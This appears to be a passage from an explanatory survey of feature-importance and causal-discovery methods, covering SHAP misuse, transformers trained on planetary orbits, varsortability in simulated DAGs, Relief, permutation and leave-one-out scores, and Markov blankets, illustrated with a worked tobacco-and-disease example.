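Wang and colleagues also reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world. The share was 16.1% among papers in leading journals. They collected many of the papers by searching until they had enough, so these figures are more reliable for their sample than for the field. People and a language model classified the papers, and the published criteria are slightly inconsistent, because a paper needed a severity grade of 4 to count but the printed scale ends at 3. The practice is clearly common, but the exact percentages are less certain.

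A smaller study tests the same inference on data designed to lead a model to use the wrong attributes. In *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024) argue that SHAP can describe a highly accurate model correctly and still credit attributes that don't appear in the equation for the outcome. They compared SHAP with methods that refit the model without an attribute and measure how much accuracy it loses. On a simulated dataset with two strongly related attributes, SHAP's scores were at an angle of 1.03 to the correct ones, where 0 is a perfect match. Refitting without one attribute at a time gave 0.12, and their own method, which does this for many subsets of attributes, gave 0.06. On another dataset with several strongly correlated attributes, refitting without one attribute at a time did worse than SHAP (0.62 against 0.45).

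Their standard of truth is the smallest set of attributes needed in the equation for the outcome. In the tobacco equations, this set contains only lung damage, so an explanation that gives smoking any credit would be wrong by this standard.

One of their own examples also shows how easily a symptom can enter a simulation unnoticed. They define the outcome and a third attribute as:

y = X₁ + X₂ + ε

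X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + ε + γ

Here ε is the noise in the outcome and γ is a small extra disturbance. A learning algorithm will use X₃ because it has the highest correlation with y. De Marchi and colleagues say that X₃ adds nothing once X₁ and X₂ are known, so refitting without it would show that it is unnecessary. That would be true if X₃ had noise of its own. But their equations use the same ε in y and X₃, so X₃ equals y + γ, a noisy measurement of the outcome. If ε has variance 1 and γ has variance 0.25, the smallest possible error variance is 0.2 with X₃ and 1 without it. Refitting would therefore also give X₃ a high score, as it would for cough.

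### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The generators so far have been short equations with invented coefficients. A known law of physics allows a more demanding test because the law should apply to many problems besides the one a model was trained on.

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them.

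Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions had an R-squared above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, starting with our solar system and giving it 1% of the true forces as examples. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

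Vafa and colleagues next trained the model to predict the size of the gravitational force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the search produced five different formulas, none of them correct. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of a mass and did not include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities directly, the search found Newton's law every time.

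In a further test, the network had to learn 100 small artificial tasks, each based on the masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in similar states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks instead of one general law.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a model can predict well without learning the full system. Researchers trained networks on sequences of moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently had the same legal next moves as the real board. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves, which was all their original training required.

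The force test may have been harder than it appears. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, but the force on it is proportional to its mass, so two planets could have nearly identical orbits and very different forces. The comparison model received the masses, while the transformer had to infer them from positions, which may contain little information about them. This is the same kind of underdetermination as in the tobacco example, and it would limit any model trained on orbits alone. But it doesn't explain why the formulas didn't include distance correctly.

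*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues represented positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not calculate the distances it needed to calculate gravity.

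The researchers trained new transformers on simpler data, in which every planet orbits the same sun and a planet's mass has no effect on its orbit. They entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions each network could use. To find out what a network represented, they looked for a weighted sum of the network's internal values that matched a physical quantity, and measured the fit by R-squared.

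| Positions available to the network | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse | Error in predicting the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

With two positions, the network's internal values encoded Newton's forces almost perfectly. With 100, they encoded Kepler's ellipses instead and represented the forces less precisely, but the network predicted better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

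This result qualifies the conclusion of Vafa and colleagues, since a transformer can represent the forces under the right conditions. But it also supports the general point, because the network did not learn them by becoming accurate. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that under Newton's law the next position depends only on the current one and the one before. Someone looking for an unknown law would not know which restriction to impose. A good fit also shows only that the information is present in the network, not that the network uses it to make predictions, and the method requires researchers to know which quantity to look for.

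The ellipse and the law of gravity give the same path for an undisturbed orbit, but they have different implications if a passing star pulls on the planet or the sun loses half its mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the forces would handle such unfamiliar cases.

### How a simulation can give away the answer

A method can also pass a test on simulated data by exploiting an accidental property of the simulation. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found such a property in tests of causal discovery, the field that develops methods for inferring causal graphs from data. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.)

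In most of these simulations, variance tends to increase along the arrows, because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds noise of its own. Reisach and colleagues define *varsortability* as the share of directed paths in the graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, counting ties as half. If it equals 1, sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance puts every cause before its effects.

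In the tobacco example, variance increases along every path, from 1 for smoking to as much as 4 for cough, so varsortability is 1. Reisach and colleagues propose a deliberately simple method, *sortnregress*, which sorts the variables by variance and then uses regression to find which earlier variables help predict each later one. With enough tobacco data, it would recover all four arrows and the correct coefficients.

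The method succeeds only because variance happens to increase in the direction of causation, so its success doesn't contradict the argument that five causal structures fit these data equally well. If cough were the root, the data would be the same, so sortnregress would return the same graph, which would be wrong. Changing the units can also make the method fail. If someone recorded smoking in units one-third as large, every value would triple and the variance would rise from 1 to 9. Sortnregress would then place smoking last, as an effect of the others, although only the scale had changed.

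Published benchmarks are often almost as varsortable as the tobacco example. Experimenters commonly draw the size of each effect at random from between 0.5 and 2, and the standard deviation of each noise term from a similar range. Reisach and colleagues found an average varsortability above 0.94 in linear simulations of this kind and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones. NOTEARS and GOLEM, two algorithms that search for the graph by continuous optimisation, had performed very well on such benchmarks, but sortnregress matched them. When Reisach and colleagues standardised the data, giving every variable the same variance, the two algorithms could no longer recover the true graph or even its Markov equivalence class.

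Standardising the data does not remove every clue, because the process that increases the variances also leaves a pattern in the covariances that a method could exploit. Reisach and colleagues also cite a competition on causal discovery in climate data, where the size of the regression coefficients happened to indicate which causal links existed. Ordinary regression on the raw data performed better than the algorithms designed to find causes.

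In real data, the units are often set by convention, and an effect may vary less than its cause. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player, whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. That distance might vary by several metres, while the misses vary by only a few centimetres.

Their evidence concerns causal discovery, not attribution scores, but the same problem can affect any method that researchers select or train using simulated systems, including the one Flaxman and colleagues analyse. Success on a simulation may depend on a property that real data lack. Failure is usually easier to interpret, because if a method can't recover the truth from clean data that meet its assumptions, we have little reason to trust it with data that may violate them.

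### Real systems with partly or mostly known causes

Some real systems also offer something to check an explanation against, because researchers have intervened in them.

In 2005, Karen Sachs and colleagues published measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in individual human immune cells, some of which they had treated with chemicals that activate or block particular molecules. Researchers often test causal discovery methods on these data by comparing the output with a graph that biologists have assembled from earlier experiments on the same molecules. The graph is only as complete as those experiments, so an arrow that appears in the output but not in the graph could be an error or a real effect that biologists haven't found yet.

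In gene perturbation screens, biologists switch off or weaken one gene at a time and measure how the activity of other genes changes. They observe the effects of interventions without relying on an agreed graph. But the effect of one gene on another may pass through several genes in between, so biologists can't immediately tell from the measurements which genes act directly on which.

For *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two physical systems simple enough to understand almost completely. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, several barometers, a hatch, a microphone and a speaker. The other is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers (filters whose relative angle determines how much light passes through both) and several light sensors. A computer can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41, and record the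 results without supervision.

The chambers' data are measurements of real air and light rather than simulated values. Gamella and colleagues derived a causal graph of each chamber from physics, its technical specifications and experiments, and checked it with further randomised experiments. An arrow from one variable to another means that setting the first changes later measurements of the second, but a missing arrow does not prove that there is no effect, since some effects may be too weak to detect. Some common causes also lie outside the system, such as changes in the atmospheric pressure outside the wind tunnel, which affect all its barometers at once.

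They tested three causal discovery methods on these data. GES uses only observations, while UT-IGSP also uses interventions but does not need to know which variables they affected. Both methods found the strong, roughly linear effects of the light source on the sensors and on the electric current, but had difficulty with the nonlinear effects of the polarisers and with some small extra lights, whose effects were noticeable only when the main light was dim or the polarisers blocked most of it. PCMCI+, a method for measurements over time, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel data, although it is designed for data of that type.

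Gamella and colleagues present these results as illustrations, not as a thorough comparison of methods. They warn that a method that works on the chambers may fail on more complicated systems, and suggest using the chambers as a basic check.

They also used the light tunnel, where they knew the causes and controlled the changes, to test whether causes predict better when conditions change. They used linear regression to predict one light sensor's reading. A model that used only the direct causes, the red, green and blue settings of the light source, had the most stable error across all the conditions they created. Models with additional, non-causal attributes were more accurate under the original conditions, but less accurate when an intervention affected those attributes directly or indirectly. Nastl and Hardt did not find this advantage for causal attributes in their 16 tasks, where the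 causal labels were uncertain and nobody had deliberately altered the non-causal attributes.

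## What attribute evaluation measures

The extra attributes in the light tunnel helped to predict the sensor reading until Gamella and colleagues intervened on them. Scoring the attributes beforehand by how well they predicted the reading would not have revealed this problem. Analysts usually evaluate attributes under the same conditions. They have a table of past cases in which nobody intervened, and they want to know which columns matter.

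Researchers developed many of the scores to choose inputs for a model, because irrelevant attributes can make a model worse. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) gives an example in which a decision-tree learner had an error rate of 24.3% with six attributes and 11.1% with only the three relevant ones. Analysts also use the scores to draw conclusions about the world, and what they may conclude depends on what the score measures. Correlation and information gain measure how strongly an attribute on its own is associated with the outcome. Relief and its successors measure whether an attribute separates cases that are otherwise alike. Leave-one-out and permutation scores measure how much accuracy a model loses without the attribute.

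### Scoring attributes one at a time

The squared correlation between an attribute and a numerical outcome is the share of the outcome's variance that a straight-line prediction from that attribute accounts for. Information gain also works for outcomes that are classes, and for relationships of any shape. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

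H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The information gain of an attribute is the average amount by which knowing its value lowers the entropy of the outcome:

information gain of A = H(outcome) − H(outcome given A)

Statisticians call the same quantity the mutual information between the attribute and the outcome. As Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance*, it is zero exactly when the two are independent. A correlation can be zero even when they are dependent. For example, if X follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and Y = X², then X determines Y completely, but the two are uncorrelated.

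Information gain calculated from a limited sample can be badly inflated. Kohavi and John describe a search for the smallest set of attributes that determines every diagnosis in a table of patients. The search would select the social security number, since no two patients share one. That number would also have the highest possible information gain in the table, although it would not help a doctor diagnose a new patient.

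A larger sample reduces this inflation for attributes whose values recur, such as blood type, but not for a number that is different for every patient. It also doesn't help with attributes that matter only in combination. In the four-attribute rule from the discussion of EXPLAIN, the class is 1 if A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3. The probability of class 1 is 1/4, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Learning A1 lowers the average entropy to 0.5 bits, a gain of 0.31. Learning only A2 or only A3 leaves the probability at 1/4, so each has a gain of 0. A2 and A3 therefore get the same score as the irrelevant A4, even though they help determine the class.

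### Relief and ReliefF

In *The Feature Selection Problem*, Kira and Rendell (1992) introduced the Relief algorithm and described it as accurate even if attributes interact. Relief compares pairs of similar cases. When the two cases belong to different classes, the few attributes on which they differ are good candidates for what separates the classes. When they belong to the same class, the attributes on which they differ evidently did not change the class.

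For an outcome with two classes, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick a case R at random.
2. Find the most similar case of the same class (the nearest hit) and the most similar case of the other class (the nearest miss).
3. Lower each attribute's score if R and the hit differ on it, and raise the score if R and the miss differ on it.
4. Repeat this for m cases in total.

All scores start at 0, and the update in step 3 is

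W(A) ← W(A) − diff(A, R, hit)/m + diff(A, R, miss)/m

For an attribute with categories, diff is 0 if the two cases have the same value and 1 if they don't. For a numerical attribute, it is the absolute difference between the two values divided by the attribute's range. The distance between two cases, which is used to find the nearest one, is the sum of diff over all the attributes.

In the exclusive-or problem, let A1, A2 and A3 each be 0 or 1, with all eight combinations equally common. The class is 1 if exactly one of A1 and A2 is 1, and 0 otherwise, so A3 is irrelevant. Knowing any one attribute leaves the class equally likely to be 0 or 1, so all three have an information gain of 0 and a correlation of 0 with the class.

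Suppose the table contains each combination once and the algorithm picks (0, 0, 0), which belongs to class 0. Its nearest hit is (0, 0, 1). The cases (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) tie as the nearest miss, so we can average them.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the nearest hit, subtracted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference from the nearest misses, added | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1 |

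The other seven cases give the same contributions, so the final scores are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. In a larger table with many copies of each combination, the nearest hit would be identical to R, and A3 would score 0 instead of −1. For the four-attribute rule, with many copies of each case, the scores are 0.58 for A1, 0.33 for A2, 0.33 for A3 and 0 for A4. Relief therefore gives positive scores to the two attributes that information gain misses.

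In a second paper from the same year, *A Practical Approach to Feature Selection*, Kira and Rendell tested Relief on parity problems, which extend exclusive-or to more attributes, with and without noise. They report that learning was faster and more accurate with Relief than with other selection algorithms. Kohavi and John note that no attribute in the parity example could substitute for another. They also found that Relief's rankings varied a lot from run to run unless the number of sampled cases was two to three times the size of the training set. They used a version that goes through every case instead of sampling at random and averages over ties, as in the table above.

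ReliefF makes the method less dependent on single neighbours and extends it to more than two classes. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2003), who later distinguished the two levels of explanation, analyse it in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of ReliefF and RReliefF*. It finds k nearest hits, and k nearest misses from each of the other classes:

W(A) ← W(A) − (1/mk) Σⱼ diff(A, R, hitⱼ) + (1/mk) Σ_C [P(C) / (1 − P(class of R))] Σⱼ diff(A, R, missⱼ from C)

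Here C runs over the classes other than R's own. The fraction in square brackets weights each class by how common it is. The weights add up to 1, so a problem with many classes does not produce larger scores just because it has more misses. RReliefF adapts the idea to numerical outcomes, where there are no hits and misses, by using how far apart two cases' outcomes are.

Detecting interactions depends on the neighbours being similar to R. If k is so large that every case counts as a neighbour, half of the hits and half of the misses in the exclusive-or problem differ from R on A1, so A1's score falls to 0. Adding many irrelevant attributes has a similar effect even when k is small, because the distance then consists mostly of differences on those attributes and the "nearest" cases are almost random.

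The update formula does not depend on what causes what. If A2 and the class are two independent coin flips, and A1 records whether they differ, the joint distribution and the scores are the same as in the exclusive-or problem. But in this system the class is one of the causes of A1, and changing A1 or A2 would not change the class. Each attribute's score of 1/2 correctly measures what someone can infer from it in combination with the other. Like the suppressor variable d, A2 is unrelated to the outcome but helps to decode another attribute.

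### Measuring the loss of accuracy

Another way to take the other attributes into account is to fit a model with all of them and measure how much worse it does when one is removed or shuffled. *Leave-one-out importance* (also leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO) refits the model without the attribute and measures how much its average error rises. *Permutation importance* keeps the original model and shuffles the attribute's values among the cases. This avoids refitting, but the model then has to predict from combinations of values that may never occur.

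All of these scores have exact values in the tobacco example except Relief's, since the RReliefF score would depend on the number of neighbours. The leave-one-out score for lung damage, for instance, is the rise in error variance from 0.50 to 0.67 when the model uses smoking and cough instead. The permutation scores are for the best predictor, (M + S)/2.

| Attribute | Squared correlation | Information gain (bits) | Leave-one-out | Permutation | True effect on disease |
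|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough (S) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Lung damage (M) | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Smoking (X) | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stained fingers (F) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every score ranks cough, a symptom, first. Correlation and information gain score smoking higher than stained fingers, but the two accuracy-based scores treat them alike, even though smoking starts the disease and stained fingers have no effect on it. The gap between cough and lung damage is widest for leave-one-out. When the model is refitted without lung damage, smoking can partly replace it because smoking is a cause of lung damage, but no other attribute carries the information that cough does.

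Permutation importance can be above zero for an attribute that is unrelated to the outcome. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues prove this in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), using two identical attributes, x₁ and x₂, and an outcome that is independent of both. All three have variance 1. The model predicts x₁ − x₂, which is always 0, the best possible prediction. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match between the two columns, so the average squared error rises from 1 to 3.

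They also found the problem in a fitted model. In simulated data, one attribute was almost an exact copy of another and neither affected the outcome. A linear model with interaction terms had an R-squared of 0.997, but it included the terms 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which cancelled in every case in the data. Permutation importance gave both attributes credit. *Conditional permutation* avoids this by shuffling a value only among cases with similar values of the other attributes. In the tobacco example, it gives cough a score of 1 and lung damage 0.33, twice their leave-one-out scores, so the two methods agree on the ranking.

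### Strong relevance and the Markov blanket

Kohavi and John wanted a definition of relevance that did not depend on any particular score, and found that existing definitions gave odd results on a variant of exclusive-or. In their example, the class is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2, but the table also includes X4, which is always the opposite of X2. Either X2 or X4 is enough alongside X1, so both are irrelevant under a definition that requires an attribute to add information to all the others. Even X1 is irrelevant under a definition that considers attributes one at a time.

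Their solution was to distinguish two degrees of relevance, both defined by the best possible classifier, which knows the true probabilities:

- An attribute is *strongly relevant* if removing it alone from the full set changes the probabilities of the outcome in at least some cases.
- An attribute is *weakly relevant* if it is not strongly relevant but would add information to some smaller set of attributes.

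An attribute that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is irrelevant. In the variant of exclusive-or, X1 is strongly relevant, and X2 and X4 are weakly relevant. In the tobacco example, lung damage and cough are strongly relevant, and smoking and stained fingers are weakly relevant. Smoking helps predict disease if lung damage is missing from the table, and stained fingers help if smoking is missing as well.

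Relevance in this sense describes the information an attribute carries about the class, and even a strongly relevant attribute may not belong in a particular model. Kohavi and John give the example of a class that is 1 if X1 and X2 are both 1, or if X3 is 1. All three attributes are strongly relevant, but if the model may only be a list of conditions that must all hold, the best one uses X3 alone and is right 87.5% of the time. A program may also select an attribute it doesn't need. In a problem with 32 cases, Kohavi and John added an attribute that matched the class 75% of the time to four attributes that determined it exactly. The decision-tree program split first on the added attribute because it had the best score of any single attribute, which left too few cases in each branch to learn the correct rule.

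The *Markov blanket* of an outcome is the smallest set of attributes that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. In a causal graph with no hidden common causes, the blanket contains the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Direct causes and effects remain informative whatever else is known. The other causes of an effect become informative once the effect is known, because the effect is a collider. For example, if x₁ = y + d, the blanket of y is x₁ and d.

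Tsamardinos and Aliferis showed in 2003 that if the data are faithful to such a graph (no effects happen to cancel), the strongly relevant attributes are exactly the members of the Markov blanket. The weakly relevant attributes are those outside the blanket with a path of arrows to the outcome, whichever way the arrows point.

This is as close as evaluation by prediction comes to finding causal structure. In the tobacco example, the blanket of disease consists of its immediate neighbours in the graph, lung damage and cough. One is a cause of disease and the other an effect, but you can't tell which is which from the blanket or the scores. The five systems that produce the same tobacco data all have this blanket. If smoking, stained fingers or lung damage is the root, lung damage causes disease and cough is an effect of it. If disease is the root, both are effects. If cough is the root, cough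 causes disease and lung damage is an effect.

Whether an attribute scores above zero also depends on which other attributes have been recorded. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, imagine that smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, and that doctors recommend gum for earache. A researcher has no data on smoking. If earache is the only attribute recorded, its score is zero because it is unrelated to cancer. If gum is added, earache scores above zero, even though the causes of cancer are the same. Among people who chew gum, those without an earache are more likely to smoke, so earache now helps to predict cancer.

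### Four meanings of "irrelevant"

Raskutti and colleagues approach the subject from the opposite end, by asking what it means for an attribute to have no importance at all. They call such a statement a *null importance*, after the null hypothesis in statistics, and sort the common versions into four kinds:

- *Functional*: changing the attribute never changes the output of the model. Narrower versions require this only near a particular case.
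- *Statistical*: the attribute is independent of the outcome, either on its own (the marginal version) or once all the other attributes are known (the conditional version).
- *Risk-based*: the best model of a given type does equally well without the attribute.
- *Causal*: setting the attribute from outside never changes the distribution of the outcome.

The table applies these definitions to the tobacco example, using (M + S)/2 as the model and average squared error to measure its performance.

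| Irrelevant in this sense? | Smoking | Lung damage | Stained fingers | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Statistical, marginal | No | No | No | No |
| Statistical, conditional | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Risk-based | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Causal | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Three of the rows are identical, and none of them matches the causal row. Raskutti and colleagues give sufficient conditions for using an answer under one notion as the answer under another. These conditions are not necessary, so two notions can agree without them, as the functional and conditional notions do here despite the noise.

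The functional and conditional notions coincide if the model is the exact, noise-free rule that produces the outcome, no attribute is determined by the others, and the rule is reasonably smooth. They differ when one attribute copies another. If X₁ = X₂ and a model predicts Y perfectly with ½X₁ + ½X₂, the output depends on both inputs, but neither adds information about Y once the other is known.

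The risk-based and conditional notions coincide if the type of model can represent the true probabilities and the measure of error is lowest only when the model gets all of them right. Straight-line models can fail the first requirement. Suppose Y = X₁², and the table also contains X₂ = X₁². X₂ adds no information to X₁, but a modeller who fits only straight lines needs it, because no straight line in X₁ can reproduce a square. Squared error fails the second requirement because a model can minimise it by getting only the average right. Under squared error, an attribute that affects how widely the outcome varies, but not its average, would have a leave-one-out score of zero.

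The marginal and causal notions coincide if someone assigned the attribute at random. This is the most important condition because it is the only one that connects a score to the effect of an intervention. Randomisation makes the people who receive one value of the attribute comparable to those who receive another, so any difference in their outcomes must come from the attribute. We must also assume that the outcome observed under a value is the one that setting this value would produce, and that every value of interest has some chance of being assigned. The probability of the outcome given an observed value is then the same as its probability after setting that value with do().

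If researchers stained the fingers of randomly chosen people with dye, the correlation between stained fingers and disease would fall from 0.41 to 0. If they randomly increased or suppressed people's coughing, the correlation for cough, which was the highest, would also fall to 0. Lung damage and smoking would still correlate with disease if researchers randomised them.

The equivalence does not extend to scores that take the other attributes into account. Suppose researchers assigned smoking at random and also recorded lung damage. The leave-one-out score for smoking would still be 0, although smoking has an effect of 1, because that effect passes through lung damage. Random assignment also does not prevent an attribute with no effect from scoring above 0. Suppose they assigned the disturbance d at random in the system x₁ = y + d. It would have no effect on y, but removing it from the model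 would still raise the error variance from 0 to half the variance of y (if y and d vary equally).

One of Raskutti and colleagues' own proposals seems to have this weakness. To isolate the direct effect of gene g on gene j in experiments that switch off one gene at a time, they propose comparing j's activity with and without g switched off, among cells in which every other gene is equally active. But some of those other genes may respond to both g and j. Holding such a gene fixed would create an association between g and j even if g has no effect on j, just as holding x₁ fixed does for d and y.

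A fourth result is that an attribute independent of the rest is marginally irrelevant whenever it is conditionally irrelevant. The reverse can fail, as it does with exclusive-or. Exclusive-or also shows a limit of the causal definition. If the class is the exclusive-or of independent attributes A1 and A2, setting A1 to 1 instead of 0 reverses the class in every case. But half of all cases belong to class 1 either way, so A1 is causally irrelevant under the definition, which depends only on the class distribution over the population. Raskutti and colleagues list such attributes as causally relevant in their simulations, which contradicts the definition but fits what most people mean by a cause.

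The simulations used ten generators, each with six attributes that had some designed role and twelve that were noise. In one generator, each attribute in a chain caused the next, and only the last appeared in the equation for the outcome. Correlation also gave high scores to the earlier attributes, which is correct by the causal standard but wrong by the conditional one. In another generator, hidden variables produced both the attributes and the outcome. All six attributes were relevant in the functional, statistical and risk-based senses, but none affected the outcome.

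Some errors came from limited data, not from the choice of standard. With 500 cases, leave-one-out failed to detect attributes that mattered only in pairs, although it can detect them in principle. The refitting procedure has to learn the interaction first, and a model that never learned it predicts just as well without one of the two attributes.

### When scores for cases, models and data conflict

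Harel and colleagues proposed requirements for a score that would behave sensibly everywhere, and proved that those requirements conflict. They consider scores for a single case and for a whole population, and for a model and for the data. Analysts may therefore have to choose between these notions rather than rely on one score.

They require the value of a set of attributes in the population to be its average value over all cases, and the importance of an attribute to be averaged in the same way. Their first theorem shows that these requirements are incompatible with the properties behind a score called *marginal contribution importance* (MCI), which is the most an attribute adds to any set of the others. A population with two equally common cases is enough to show why.

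| | First case | Second case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A alone | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Value of B alone | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Value of A and B together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most A adds is 1 in both cases. In the first, either attribute is enough, so A adds 1 when it comes first. In the second, both are necessary, so A adds 1 when it comes after B. Its average importance across the two cases is therefore 1. But using the population values in the last column, A adds only 1/2, whether it comes first or second. The two results conflict because the maximum of an average can be smaller than the average of the maxima. Shapley values avoid this conflict by taking averages instead of maxima, and they give A 1/2 in both cases and in the population.

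The second theorem does concern Shapley values. Harel and colleagues require that if a model predicts the outcome perfectly, each attribute has the same importance for the model as for the data. They prove that a Shapley score can satisfy this only if every set of attributes has a value of zero for the data. The proof uses attributes that carry the same information, such as height in centimetres and height in inches. One perfect model may use only centimetres and another only inches. Each attribute then scores zero for one of the models, so its score for the data would also have to be zero.

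The theorem assumes that an attribute the model doesn't use gets a score of zero, as it does with interventional Shapley values. Observational values depend only on the predictions and the data, so they would be the same for all perfect models, but they can credit attributes that a model ignores. The theorem therefore rules out reading a model's interventional score, however accurate the model, as a score for the data it was trained on, but it doesn't show that importance is a meaningless idea. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of requirements are possible.

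### What a high score and a zero score allow one to say

Ewald and colleagues set out which conclusions about the data each kind of score supports. They note that no single score can measure more than one type of association. Most of their rules assume the best possible model, which they say is virtually impossible to guarantee in practice. The table combines their rules for leave-one-out and permutation importance with the properties of the two simpler scores. It applies to exact scores computed from unlimited data.

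| Score | If it is above zero | If it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | The attribute and the outcome are associated. | There is no straight-line association. |
| Information gain | The attribute and the outcome are associated. | They are independent. |
| Leave-one-out, with the best possible models | The attribute adds information to all the others. | It adds nothing that the chosen measure of error rewards. |
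| Permutation | The model's output depends on the attribute. | Shuffling the attribute doesn't change the model's average error. |

An analyst can conclude from a positive permutation score that the attribute is associated with the outcome only by also assuming that the attribute is independent of the other attributes among cases with the same outcome. This assumption clearly fails for lung damage and smoking, and it holds for few attributes in real tables.

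With limited data, a score near zero may be too small to detect. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, the outcome is X₄ + X₅ + X₄X₅ plus noise, and the table also includes X₃, which differs slightly from X₄. X₄ therefore adds information to all the other attributes, but its leave-one-out score is only about a hundredth of the score for X₅, and Ewald and colleagues say that only X₅ adds information. Scores can also be too high. A model that has overfitted its training data can make pure noise look important, so Ewald and colleagues advise calculating scores on cases that the model was not trained on.

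A high leave-one-out score narrows down how an attribute is causally related to the outcome only if the data are faithful to a causal graph and no common causes are hidden. The attribute must then be a direct cause of the outcome, a direct effect of it, or another cause of a direct effect. Without those assumptions, it may be none of these. For example, if nobody had recorded smoking or lung damage, stained fingers would have a positive leave-one-out score alongside cough.

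A score of zero is equally unreliable as evidence that an attribute has no effect. The only zero in the table that supports this conclusion is an information gain of zero for a randomly assigned attribute, and even then the conclusion applies to the population, not to each person in it. From the tobacco scores, an analyst can say that cough improves the prediction of disease among people with the same smoking, lung damage and stained fingers, and that smoking does not improve the prediction once lung damage is known. It would be false to shorten the second statement to "smoking doesn't matter".

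## What redundancy between attributes reveals and hides

Smoking and stained fingers both have a leave-one-out score of zero in the tobacco example because they are redundant. An attribute A is redundant given a set B of other attributes if A helps to predict the outcome Y when B is missing, but adds nothing once B is known:

P(Y given A and B) = P(Y given B)

Whether an attribute is redundant depends on the set B. Smoking, for example, is redundant given lung damage but not given stained fingers. The definition does not involve causes, so attributes with very different causal roles can satisfy it.

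### Duplicates, proxies and mediated causes

| Redundant attribute | Example | Effect on disease |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Packs a day, given cigarettes a day | The same as the original's, because both columns record one quantity |
| Proxy | Stained fingers, given smoking | 0 |
| Mediated cause | Smoking, given lung damage | 1 |

An analyst can spot an exact duplicate because the two columns always match. But observational data, however much there is, may not be enough to distinguish a proxy from a cause whose whole effect passes through a measured mediator. Among the five observationally equivalent tobacco systems, smoking is a mediated cause with an effect of 1 when smoking is the root, and a proxy with an effect of 0 when lung damage is the root. In both cases, smoking is redundant given lung damage.

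Measurement error can also hide redundancy. Suppose the clinic's reading of lung damage is M′ = M + noise, where the noise has variance 1. If cough is left out, the best predictor of disease is (X + M′)/2. Smoking now has a weight of 0.5 because it helps to correct the reading, although the causes have not changed.

### What different models do with copies

In their 2008 paper, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko tested how EXPLAIN, which hides one attribute at a time, treats duplicated attributes. EXPLAIN gave every copy equal credit with naive Bayes but credited only one copy with a decision tree. Nearest neighbours and a neural network produced other patterns.

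To see how such differences arise, suppose an attribute A matches the class in 80% of cases, both classes are equally common, and the dataset contains A twice. The table below gives the predicted probability of class 1 when both copies are 1.

| Model | Prediction | Score of A | Score of its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Decision tree | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

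Naive Bayes treats A and its copy as separate pieces of evidence. Each multiplies the odds by 4, so the model gives odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, when the true probability is 0.80. The decision tree splits on A, after which the copy adds no information. It could equally well have split on the copy instead.

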